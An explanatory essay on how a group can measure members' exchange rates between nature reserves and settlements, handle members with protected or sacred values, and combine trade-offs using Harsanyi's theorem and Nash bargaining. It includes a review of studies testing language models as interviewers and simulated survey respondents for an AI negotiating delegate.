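An exchange rate is a kind of selling price, because it is compensation for a loss. In most contingent valuation surveys, people state a buying price, which tends to be lower. Johnston and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which hunters said they would pay less for a goose-hunting permit than they actually accepted when selling one. When asked to imagine selling, they overstated their real selling price by about 60 percent. A survey about buying reserves could therefore make the group's rate too low, and one about imaginary sales could make it too high.

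There is much less evidence on selling than on buying. Only 5 of the 159 comparisons in Kanya and colleagues' review involved selling prices, and Murphy and colleagues left such comparisons out because there were too few to analyze. Their correction factors may not fit a group that is giving up reserves.

A survey can detect the gap by asking for both rates. Ben might want 2 units of settlement to give up a unit of reserve, but be willing to give up only 1 unit of settlement to gain a unit of reserve. Standard theory predicts almost no difference for such a small trade. If the gap persists when Ben sees both answers side by side, the delegate could use 2 when giving up reserve and 1 when gaining it, and make no trade at rates in between.

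Another problem is that members' answers may not rise enough with quantity. Suppose Chen wants 90 units of settlement for 10 units of reserve, but only 180 for 100 units. The first answer implies a rate of 9 and the second a rate of 1.8, so whoever picks the quantity in the question also decides whether Chen seems to oppose the sale. Scarcity can't explain this, since it would normally make Chen want more than ten times as much for 100 units as for 10. Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that stated-preference surveys can detect differences in quantity. A stricter test is whether answers rise enough. A group can run it by asking about different quantities well apart in the survey, so that members don't simply multiply their earlier answer.

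Importance ratings have a related weakness, because they depend on the range of outcomes people have in mind. Suppose a member gives 60 points to reserves and 40 to settlements when the choice involves up to 100 units of reserve and up to 500 of settlement. A unit of reserve is then worth 60/100 = 0.6 points, a unit of settlement is worth 40/500 = 0.08, and the rate is 7.5. If only 300 units of settlement are available and the member still answers 60 and 40, the rate falls to 4.5. That change turns a reason to reject the outsider's offer of 5 into a reason to accept it. A member whose rate was still 7.5 would have raised the rating for reserves to about 71.

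Even carefully measured weights have to be converted before they give exchange rates. In the heart transplant study, the researchers rescaled every objective to run from 0 to 1, then found an average weight of 0.37 for years of life gained and 0.04 for distance traveled. This means that going from the bottom to the top of the life-years scale matters about nine times as much as doing the same for distance. To get a rate between a year and a mile, you divide each weight by the size of its objective's original range. The simplest safeguard is to state the ranges in the question, then ask it again with a different range to see whether the ratings change.

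### Language models as interviewers and stand-ins

Forty questions is a lot to ask of every member each time a new deal comes up. One alternative is to have a language model interview members once and predict their answers. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested this with 46 adults. A model interviewed each participant about their life for roughly an hour. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflict, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their answers from the interview.

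With the interviews, the model got 40.0 percent right. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7 percent, and the same model without any information about the person scored 39.2 percent. According to a third model's review of the errors, in 85 percent of them the interview contained nothing that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did improve guesses about personality type, so they captured something about the participants, but not how those participants would settle a conflict between values.

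Asking about the trade-offs themselves works better. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models each participant's choices between transplant systems and written explanations of those choices. For the 13 people who gave explanations, the models correctly predicted between 65 and 73 percent of the held-back choices. Adding the participant's fitted weights raised the best result to 79.2 percent, but a simple formula using only the weights scored 82.3 percent. With so few people, the gap between those two results could be chance, but there was no sign that the explanations helped the models predict choices that the formula did not.

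A model's estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They asked the models what the person would pay for each option, and separately what price change would make two options equally attractive. The two methods should agree, but depending on the model, their results differed by more than chance in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons. In 2 to 13 percent, they implied opposite preferences. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, who are also inconsistent, so their results show only that a delegate shouldn't treat the two kinds of estimate as interchangeable.

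Some researchers go further and replace the respondents with simulations. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published choice experiments with simulated respondents who matched the original participants' demographics. The simulations often got the direction of an effect right but frequently missed its size, and none passed the test of matching individuals' choices. Getting the size wrong is a serious failing for anyone who wants an exchange rate, because the rate is a ratio of two sizes. Knowing only that Chen likes both reserves and settlements doesn't tell us how much of one he would trade for the other. The researchers used cheaper and older models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

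Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, report a much better result. They built simulated customers from Reddit users' past posts and had them predict which of two monitor features each user would later say they preferred. The reported accuracy is 87.73 percent, which would be 143 of the 163 cases, although the paper counts 149 correct answers. The paper compares this accuracy with random guessing, at 50 percent, but not with always picking the more popular feature, which was so hard to beat in Su and colleagues' study. People who post about monitors have also often revealed their tastes in them already, whereas few members will have left a similar record of how they trade reserves against settlements.

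Simulated respondents also tend to differ from one another less than people do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) matched 14,000 of them to participants in the European Social Survey. The real answers to 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the simulated ones along about five. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations given detailed personal data were better at telling people apart than those given only demographics, but their answers still correlated only modestly with the real people's. In a group like the one in the running example, such a simulation might well move Chen's rate toward Ana's and Ben's and hide the disagreement the delegate most needs to know about.

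A model with too little information about a member may also fill the gap with its own trade-offs. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fitted logit models to the choices that language models made as travel assistants. The language models' implied willingness to pay was generally higher than human benchmarks and changed with the prompt. An AI delegate should therefore work from rates that members have given and checked, and consult the members again when a deal involves a value that the survey left out.

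## Handling members who refuse to trade a value at any rate

Some members won't name an exchange rate. Suppose Chen is asked how much settlement would make up for a lost unit of reserve, and says that no amount would instead of answering 9. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that people won't trade for other things, especially money. Researchers usually detect a protected value by describing an act, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Anyone who answers "This is not acceptable no matter how great the benefits" counts as having one.

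People commonly refuse to trade a value, whatever the rate. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, asked 396 people online about cutting down rainforest trees, and 76 percent refused in this way. Some respondents in surveys that IDinsight ran for the charity evaluator GiveWell also refused to trade lives against income.

A closely related term is "sacred value", which is something a community treats as infinitely important and beyond comparison with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off is a proposal to exchange a sacred value for an ordinary one. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that when a proposal puts a price on a sacred value, people respond with outrage and with "moral cleansing", or efforts to reaffirm the value.

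### What a refusal can mean

Chen's answer is compatible with at least three views. One is that reserves have lexical priority, meaning that settlements matter only when two options contain equal amounts of reserve. This amounts to an infinite exchange rate. The term comes from dictionary order, where the second letters of two words matter only when the first letters match.

Chen may instead object to the act of selling a reserve. Baron and Spranca think protected values come from rules against certain acts, because people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives the example of people who say they shouldn't buy stock in a company that destroys forests, even if buying it wouldn't affect the forests.

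Finally, Chen may be unable to compare a wetland with a town. If Chen were exactly indifferent between 100 units of reserve and 900 of settlement, Chen would choose 910 of settlement over the same 100 of reserve. If Chen still can't choose at 910 or 1,000, there is no single rate to record.

A few more questions can help to separate these views:

| Question for Chen | Reserves come first | Rule against selling reserves | Unable to compare |
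|---|---|---|---|
| Would you sell 10 units of reserve if that saved 50 elsewhere? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would you sell 1 unit for a million units of settlement? | No | No | Probably |
| Would you let 10 units decay if the money saved built 100 units of settlement? | No | Perhaps | Unsure |

The "perhaps" reflects a disagreement among researchers. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found in three experiments that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm by acting, compared with letting it happen. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that protected values accompanied a duty to act more often than a ban on acting. If Chen feels such a duty, excusing Chen from taking part in the sale won't be enough, because Chen will also want to stop Ana and Ben.

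Survey researchers often call refusals "protest responses" and treat them as a flaw in the survey. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a paper on modeling moral preferences, points out that this kind of decision isn't neutral. Modeling a refusal as a quirk in how someone answers questions assumes that it isn't a basic commitment.

### Why an infinite rate can't go into an average

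If r stands for Chen's rate, the average of the three members' rates is

(1 + 2 + r) / 3 = 1 + r/3

Any r above 15 pushes the average past the outsider's limit of 6, and an infinite r rules out every sale of reserves. Giving Chen less weight doesn't fix this, because even 1 percent of infinity is infinite. A yes-or-no vote avoids the problem.

Baron and Leshner point out that a second difficulty arises when members have opposite protected values. If Ana refuses just as firmly to give up any housing, a sale brings an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and the difference between them is undefined.

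A member with several protected values, which they refuse to trade at any rate, may still be able to rank them. Baron and Leshner asked participants to imagine being president and having to choose between cuts to two programs, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. When both programs involved protected values, participants thought in 66 percent of cases that it wouldn't be immoral to cut either one to spare the other. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, had 1,200 Palestinians rank eight values, most of which were sacred to most of them, and used the ranks to measure each value's relative importance.

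### Whether refusals survive questioning

Baron and Leshner suspected that some people refuse because they haven't tried to imagine a large enough benefit. In one experiment, 63 people said whether eight acts could ever be acceptable. Some of them then tried to think of benefits that would justify the acts, either all eight or half of them, and everyone answered again. Among those who reconsidered half of the acts, refusals fell from 48 to 34 percent for those acts and barely changed for the others (46 and 47 percent). In another experiment, which gave people more ways to qualify their answers from the start, refusals fell only from 57 to 54 percent overall, which could be chance.

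The kind of benefit people thought of also matters for a group that wants to trade reserves for settlements. Participants reconsidered 51 refusals and withdrew 17. But most of the benefits they named were of the same kind as the loss, such as saving many species by sacrificing a few. They named a different kind of benefit, such as human lives, in only 9 cases, and withdrew the refusal in 6 of those. Questioning might therefore persuade Chen to swap one reserve for a larger one without making Chen more willing to give one up for housing.

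People who refuse to trade a value at any rate may still accept small risks to it. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, such as causing a wild plant to go extinct. When participants had said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even if it did no harm, they still approved it 43 percent of the time if its benefits were certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10 chance of harm, they approved it 7.5 percent of the time. Someone with an infinite rate would reject both risks, though people may treat a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero.

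In principle, such answers can be turned into a rate. If Chen would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a unit of reserve for 0.05 units of settlement, Chen's rate is at most 0.05 / 0.001 = 50. Baron and Leshner suggest extrapolating from small harms to large ones, but leave open whether respondents would accept the result. Chen could reasonably reply that everyone has to take small risks, and that taking one doesn't mean agreeing to trade reserve for settlement.

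The form of the question matters too. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students a set of dilemmas. In one, a dam would wipe out 20 species of fish unless someone opened it, but opening it would kill other species downstream. Half of the students stated the largest number of extinctions they would cause to save the 20 species. The others answered yes or no to causing 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 extinctions. Students with more protected values accepted fewer losses when asked for a maximum (a correlation of −0.57) but more losses when asked yes-or-no questions (0.38).

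Bartels and Medin suggest that the first version draws attention to whether to act at all, and the second to the overall result. They compare this to a family heirloom, which an owner may not want to sell at any price but, once they decide to sell, will want as much as possible for. The sample was small, and students who gave the same answer to all five questions may have ignored the numbers. Still, a surveyor who used only one version could easily misjudge how firm Chen's refusal is.

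### When some harm is unavoidable

In six studies with 2,152 participants in total, Berman and Kupor found that people trade more readily once they can't avoid doing some harm. In the rainforest study, participants chose between building one water-treatment plant without clearing any land and building five by clearing one acre. They also chose between building one plant by clearing one acre and building five by clearing two. In both cases, building four more plants required clearing one more acre.

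| Participants | Chose five plants when they could avoid clearing any forest | Chose five plants when they had to clear at least an acre |
|---|---|---|
| With a protected value | 42.0% | 67.1% |
| Without one | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Of the people who had just said that no benefit could justify cutting down rainforest trees, 42 percent chose to cut some down for four water-treatment plants. A single survey answer is therefore weak evidence of an absolute refusal.

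In most of the studies, the second unit of harm brought a larger benefit than the first, so participants may have been responding partly to the larger benefit. Berman and Kupor checked this with a version of the trolley problem, in which people can push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save others. When nobody had to be pushed, 25.5 percent chose to push one person to save three. When participants had to push at least one person, 59.3 percent pushed a second if that saved more additional people than the first push, and 38.6 percent did so if it saved fewer. Unavoidable harm therefore still made participants more willing to push when the second push saved fewer people, but the effect was smaller.

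An outsider could exploit this by offering only packages in which members lose some reserve. The delegate should therefore show members the disagreement point, at which they lose none, alongside every offer.

### Why a higher offer can make things worse

Offering more to a member who refuses a trade can backfire. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments within surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All participants opposed compromise on the issues at stake, and some thought it was wrong whatever the benefit. Among the settlers, 46 percent thought this about giving up land.

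Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version for settlers was that Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank, there would be a Palestinian state alongside Israel, and refugees would not return to Israel. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to many of them. This concession was symbolic because the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel.

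Money made the deals more acceptable to people who opposed compromise but didn't consider the issue sacred. Among those who considered it sacred, money increased anger and support for violence. Symbolic concessions instead cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter among settlers with sacred values, and roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among Palestinian students.

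Later results are mixed. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal to end the country's nuclear energy program and 579 about one to end a nuclear weapons program. About one in seven treated the program they were asked about as sacred. Among them, adding $40 billion or a threat of sanctions reduced support for the energy deal but had no clear effect on support for the weapons deal. Only 75 people considered weapons sacred, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect, and a direct comparison didn't establish that the results of the two experiments differed.

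Sheikh and colleagues list further replications in Indonesia and India. They also report that offering money for concessions on the right of return backfired even among people who didn't call that right sacred, so asking people whether a value is sacred doesn't reliably identify who will react badly. Overlapping teams ran these studies, mostly with hypothetical deals, and there doesn't seem to be an independent preregistered replication. The evidence is good enough to advise against opening with an offer of money, but not to predict how any one person will react.

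If Chen does react this way, covering Chen's loss from Ana and Ben's 700 credits could make matters worse. Chen might respond better if the outsider gave up something it considers sacred. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two important values. Some choices are tragic, but calling a choice tragic just to quiet Chen doesn't answer Chen's objection.

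### Four ways to include a refusal in the group's stance

If Chen still refuses after careful questioning, whoever builds the group's stance has four main options. They lead to different decisions on the same offer:

| Treatment of Chen's refusal | Group rate | Decision on the offer of 5 for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the delegate to sell reserves | None needed | Reject |
| Enter a high but finite rate, such as 50, in the average | 17.7 | Reject |
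| Cap each member's influence at 100 points | 2.6 | Accept |
| Leave reserves out of the bargain | None needed | Reject |

A ban on selling reserves is a hard constraint, so no benefit can outweigh it. Humanitarian negotiators already work with such limits. Their mandates generally specify red lines that they may not set or revise themselves, according to *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024), a study of AI tools for these negotiators.

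A constraint takes Chen's refusal literally, and there are good arguments for doing so. Baron and Leshner quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores the possibility that people value an endangered species as unique and irreplaceable, under norms that forbid certain trades. Even someone who cares only about consequences may do best to follow an absolute rule if people are bad at recognizing justified exceptions. Baron and Leshner's example is terrorism, since most terrorists believe they serve the greater good and almost none have been right. Similarly, Chen may have seen officials justify selling one reserve after another, and may oppose all sales for that reason, without believing that reserves are infinitely valuable.

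The main argument against a constraint is that it makes other members worse off. Here Ana and Ben miss out on gains of 700 credits, and if every member can add constraints, there may soon be nothing left to trade. A narrower constraint would block fewer trades. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes moral obligations as thresholds, with some trade-offs allowed above the threshold but none below it. A group with 1,000 units of reserve could tell its delegate never to go below 900, which would permit this sale but not another. That might satisfy Chen if Chen is worried about running out of reserves, but not if Chen objects to selling them at all.

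A high but finite rate keeps the delegate from rejecting a huge benefit because of a tiny loss. With Chen's rate set at 50, the group would turn down this outsider's offer but accept an offer of 20 for 1. The drawback is that somebody has to invent the rate. The exact number hardly matters for this outsider, since any rate above 15 prevents a deal. If a far better offer arrives, the delegate can ask Chen about it instead of relying on the invented rate.

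Capping each member's influence prevents any one of them from dictating the result. Suppose each member divides 100 points between a unit of reserve and a unit of settlement. Ana splits them 50–50, Ben 67–33 and Chen 100–0, so reserves receive 2.6 times as many points as settlements. If Chen had valued a unit of reserve at 9 units of settlement, the split would have been 90–10 and the group rate 2.2. Chen's refusal therefore changes the group rate only slightly, which is fair to Ana and Ben but treats a moral objection as another strong preference. The result also depends on the units. If the group counted settlement in units a tenth the size, the same method would give a rate equivalent to 2.1 in the original units.

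Leaving reserves out of the bargain makes most sense when the group has other things to trade. One reason to leave them out is that a moral dispute can spoil an unrelated agreement. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reports an experiment in which people read a message in favor of joining a Pacific trade pact. Support for the pact was about 13 percentage points lower when the message also took a position on abortion that the reader opposed. The experiment tested persuasion, not bargaining, but a delegate who puts a sacred value into a package could run into the same problem. Leaving a value off the agenda doesn't protect it, so the delegate still has to check whether deals about other things would damage the reserves.

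None of these options suits a member who can't compare the two values. That member could abstain, or give a range of acceptable rates instead of a single rate. If Chen's rule covers only Chen's own acts, the group could also divide the reserves and let the delegate trade only Ana's and Ben's shares.

### Telling a sincere refusal from a strategic one

A hard constraint gives a veto to anyone who claims a protected value, so a member who only wants a more favorable exchange rate has a reason to claim one. Baron and Leshner say that false claims are a common ploy in negotiations. Lim and Baron studied protected values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States and found that these values didn't appear to result from posturing. But people have less reason to posture in a survey than in a group about to make a deal.

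To detect bluffing, the group can look for inconsistencies. A bluffer's resistance should weaken as the payment rises, while a sincere refuser should stay firm or become angry. But a bluffer can fake anger, and a sincere person can change their mind, as many of Baron and Leshner's participants did. A member's behavior isn't decisive either, because people often break rules they sincerely hold and feel guilty about it. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and identity, describes a brain-scan study that linked sacred political statements to activity in regions involved in retrieving rules, but that link can't show whether a particular member is honest.

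Asking members for their refusals early is more promising. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders stated their red lines separately before joint talks. Each side listed actions it would not take and actions it would not accept from the other side. Ana, Ben and Chen could do the same before they hear any offers, when it is harder to tell which refusals would bring a better price. Chen would also have to state the rule generally enough that it applied equally to sales Chen might later want.

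The group could go further and require members to give something up for each constraint, such as some of their say over other terms. This would discourage some bluffing, but sincere members would also have to give something up to protect a value that they believe should never have been open to trade.

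## What Harsanyi's theorem says about combining members' trade-offs

Averaging the members' rates can give different group rates depending on which value the rates are measured in. Ana's, Ben's and Chen's rates of 1, 2 and 9 units of settlement for a unit of reserve average 4. If the group instead records how much reserve each member would give up for a unit of settlement, the rates are 1, 1/2 and 1/9. These average 0.537, which is equivalent to 1.86 units of settlement for a unit of reserve. With the same preferences, the delegate would now give up a unit of reserve for 3 units of settlement, a trade that the average of 4 rules out.

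The gap widens as members disagree more. If Chen's rate were 16, averaging in settlement per reserve would give 6.3, which is above the outsider's limit, while averaging in reserve per settlement would give 1.9. If Chen refused to sell at any price, the first average would be infinite and the second would be 2.

Each average is equivalent to adding up the members' utilities on a different scale. If a unit of settlement is worth 1 point to every member, a unit of reserve is worth 1, 2 and 9 points to them. Reserve then totals 12 points against 3 for settlement, so the group's rate is 12 / 3 = 4. If a unit of reserve is instead worth 1 point to every member, Ben's numbers shrink to half their former size and Chen's to a ninth. Chen then has much less influence on the total, and the rate falls to 1.86. The median rate is 2 and the geometric mean is 2.6 whichever way the group records the rates,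 but that alone is a weak reason to use either.

### The theorem and why it holds

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from conditions that a group's preferences should meet, and proved that any group that meets them adds up its members' utilities. In its usual modern form, the theorem has three conditions:

1. Each member's preferences among lotteries obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
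2. The group's preferences among the same lotteries obey them too.
3. The Pareto condition holds. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if some members prefer one and the rest are indifferent, the group prefers it.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each member's preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the member can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that a member who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third lottery to both options doesn't change which one the member prefers. Continuity requires that any outcome, however bad, can be outweighed if its chance is small enough. The theorem doesn't cover a member who refuses to trade away reserves at any exchange rate, which violates continuity, or one who can't compare reserves with settlements, which violates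 completeness.

The members must also agree on the probabilities in each lottery, and the theorem fails if they don't. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that often nobody knows the probabilities at all.

When the conditions hold, there are positive weights a and a constant b such that, for every lottery L,

W(L) = a_1 × U_1(L) + a_2 × U_2(L) + … + a_n × U_n(L) + b

Here W is the group's utility and U_i is member i's. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato sets out how the weights depend on the Pareto condition. If the group only has to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, some weights may be negative. If it must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight is negative. All the weights are positive only under the full condition above.

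Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Imagine a coin toss that gives them an apple and a strawberry on heads and two coconuts on tails. Compare it with a toss that gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry on tails. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, and the group must be too. If the group's utility for two coconuts is 0, this means that

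½ × W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ × W(apple, coconut) + ½ × W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the group's utility for giving both people their fruit equals the sum of its utilities for giving Ann hers and giving Bob his. If Bob is certain to get a coconut, the group must also rank lotteries over Ann's fruit as she does, so its utility for her fruit is her own utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight. The same reasoning applies to Bob's fruit.

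Ana, Ben and Chen share their reserves, so nobody can change what one of them gets without affecting the others, but a more general argument covers their case. By the Pareto condition, the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two deals gives each member, and the group, a utility halfway between its values for the two deals. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because no other function always preserves these halfway points.

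*Harsanyi's trick*, a philosophy blog post, presents a proof along these lines and objects that its assumptions already contain its conclusion. Suppose someone values holidays only for their remoteness and duration, and treats the remoteness of a lottery between two trips as the average of the two trips' remoteness. Much the same proof then shows that the value of a holiday is its remoteness plus its duration. But remoteness could be measured in kilometers or in the logarithm of kilometers, and the result can't be right for both.

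The objection works for holidays because averaging the remoteness of two trips is only a convention. But a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is built from a member's choices so that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The logarithm of that scale wouldn't have this property. The objection is more serious if someone puts another quantity, such as happiness, into the sum.

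### How much the weights decide

For Ana, Ben and Chen, the theorem gives

group rate = (a_Ana × 1 + a_Ben × 2 + a_Chen × 9) / (a_Ana + a_Ben + a_Chen)

With positive weights, this can be any number strictly between 1 and 9. If Ana and Ben have equal weights, the decision on the outsider's offer depends on Chen's share of the total weight:

| Chen's share of the weight | Group rate | What the delegate does |
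|---|---|---|
| Under 47% | Below 5 | Accepts 5 for 1 |
| 47% to 60% | Between 5 and 6 | Holds out for a better price |
| Over 60% | Above 6 | Makes no deal with this outsider |

All three members would object to rates below 1 or above 9, so the group could rule those out without a theorem. The theorem also requires the weights to stay the same from deal to deal. Suppose the delegate, using a rate of 2, sells 100 units of reserve for 300 units of settlement. Later, Chen has more influence, and the delegate uses a rate of 6 to buy the reserve back for 500. The group now has its original reserves but 200 fewer units of settlement, which all three members think is worse.

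Members can agree on a group rate without agreeing on the weights. A group rate of 4 could come from equal weights, or from 45 percent for Ana, 20 percent for Ben and 35 percent for Chen. According to Pivato's statement of the theorem, only one set of weights fits (apart from multiplying them all by the same number) if, for each member, there are two lotteries that differ in value only to that member. Lotteries over reserves and settlements can't meet this condition here, since any change that leaves Ana and Ben indifferent also leaves Chen indifferent. Including private credits can satisfy it, because a credit paid to Chen needn't matter to anyone else.

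Equal weights mean nothing until something fixes the unit of each person's utility, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Several rules can fix this unit, and they lead to different group rates. The rates of 4 and 1.86 both come from equal weights, on different scales. Equal weights might still seem fair, and *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that one could add them as an extra assumption. Harsanyi himself had another argument for them, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member.

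### Whether the sum measures well-being

Harsanyi thought he had found a new basis for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures well-being, a criticism that John Weymark later developed.

In Nash's example, Mr. Smith's choices among gambles put a Buick at 70 and a Cadillac at 100. A Buick might do him 70 percent as much good as a Cadillac, or it might do him only half as much good and he dislikes gambling. He would choose the same gambles in either case, so his choices can't show which explanation is right.

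Squaring the utility of every option, lotteries included, would put the Buick at 4,900 and the Cadillac at 10,000 without changing which options Smith prefers. The squared numbers would only lose the convenient property that a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities. Weymark concluded that the group's formula being a sum means little, because it is a sum only on scales with this property.

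Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), distinguishes two objections to Harsanyi. The first is that he showed only that the group maximizes a weighted sum, whereas utilitarians want everyone to count equally. Greaves accepts this. The second is that he had no right to use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to measure how much better one outcome is than another for the same person. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give "twice as much better" a precise meaning. Similarly, if one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, it could have twice the width, twice the area on each face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which.

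The philosopher John Broome also doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another. He suggests that amounts of personal good are defined so that they add up to the general good. The philosopher Jake Nebel rejects this and prefers the view that people's well-being can be compared in some independent way. If it can, Sen's question has a real answer. Greaves considers a few possible methods, such as counting the smallest steps between levels of happiness or measuring the brain activity that produces it, but they rest on unsettled or doubtful assumptions.

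Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without relying on what words mean. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up well-being, measured independently of lotteries. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The ranking is then both a sum of well-being and a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Given enough variety among the members, both can be true only if each person's well-being differs from their utility only in its zero and unit. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore maximize a weighted sum of well-being.

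Harsanyi's theorem depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries. Someone who thinks that well-being and utility can differ can reply that a utilitarian should sometimes overrule a gamble that everyone wants, because people are too cautious or too reckless for their own good. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that one can reject Harsanyi's conditions, but argue that this is a different objection from saying that the theorem is irrelevant to utilitarianism.

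A delegate can ignore most of this dispute. To judge an offer, the delegate needs to know which deals the members want, and their utilities describe that even when the deals are risky. If the outsider might go bankrupt before building anything, the delegate needs to know how willing Ana is to take that risk, but not whether her caution reflects her well-being. That last question matters when members want to claim that their stance does the most good, or to give more weight to whoever would suffer most. The complaint that Greaves accepts matters in any case, because the group can't calculate a rate without weights.

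### Diamond's objection about fairness

A weighted sum takes no account of whether everyone had a chance to benefit. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to this with an example in which one of two people will get a utility of 1 and the other 0. The group can either give the 1 to the first person or toss a coin to decide who gets it. With equal weights, the expected total is 1 either way, so the group must be indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave the second person a "fair shake". Similarly, if the group rate were exactly 5, the group would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting the outsider's offer. Under Harsanyi's conditions, it couldn't prefer to decide by tossing a coin, even though that would give both sides a chance.

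Mongin and Pivato describe two replies from Harsanyi. He first argued that groups should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals, but Sen answered that the example calls those standards into question. Harsanyi also argued that who each person turned out to be was already the result of a lottery, so a second lottery added nothing. The second reply is little help to a real group, because members such as Chen already know who they are.

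A better reply is that a group that prefers tossing a coin may never stop tossing. If the coin favors the sale, the group again faces a choice between selling for certain and tossing, and by Diamond's reasoning it should toss again. The group can avoid this by agreeing in advance that the first toss is final, but then its preferences depend on chances that have already passed.

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal dropped Harsanyi's requirement that the group obey independence, and allowed the group's utility to include squares and products of the members' utilities. For example, a group could maximize u_1 + u_2 + u_1 × u_2, where u_1 and u_2 are the two people's expected utilities. In Diamond's example, the coin toss then scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, while giving the first person the 1 for certain scores 1. Marc Fleurbaey kept expected utility for the group but applied the Pareto condition only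 when there is no risk or when everyone faces the same risk. His rule reduces inequality in final outcomes, but if it treats the two people alike, it is still indifferent between Diamond's coin toss and giving one person the 1 for certain.

A group that cares about inequality in final outcomes can end up overruling all its members. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people can toss a coin to decide who gets a utility of 81 and who gets 9, or who gets 64 and who gets 25. Both prefer the first gamble, which gives each of them 45 on average instead of 44.5. But a group that adds up the square roots of their final utilities scores the first gamble at 12 and the second at 13, so it chooses the one both people like less.

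### Adding gains or multiplying them

Nash's solution to the bargaining problem is the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. A group can use the same rule among its members. Suppose a second outsider wants to build a road across land that no member cares about. In return, the outsider offers the group 200 units of settlement, or 400 if the group also gives up 40 units of reserve.

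| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Chen's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units of settlement | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 8,000,000 |
| 400 units of settlement for 40 of reserve | 360 | 320 | 40 | 720 | 4,608,000 |

The sum favors the larger deal, but the product favors the smaller one because it is very sensitive to small gains, and Chen gains only 40 from the larger deal. Under Nash's rule, no member may end up below the disagreement point, so the group would also reject the original offer of 500 for 100 unless Ana and Ben paid Chen at least 400 credits.

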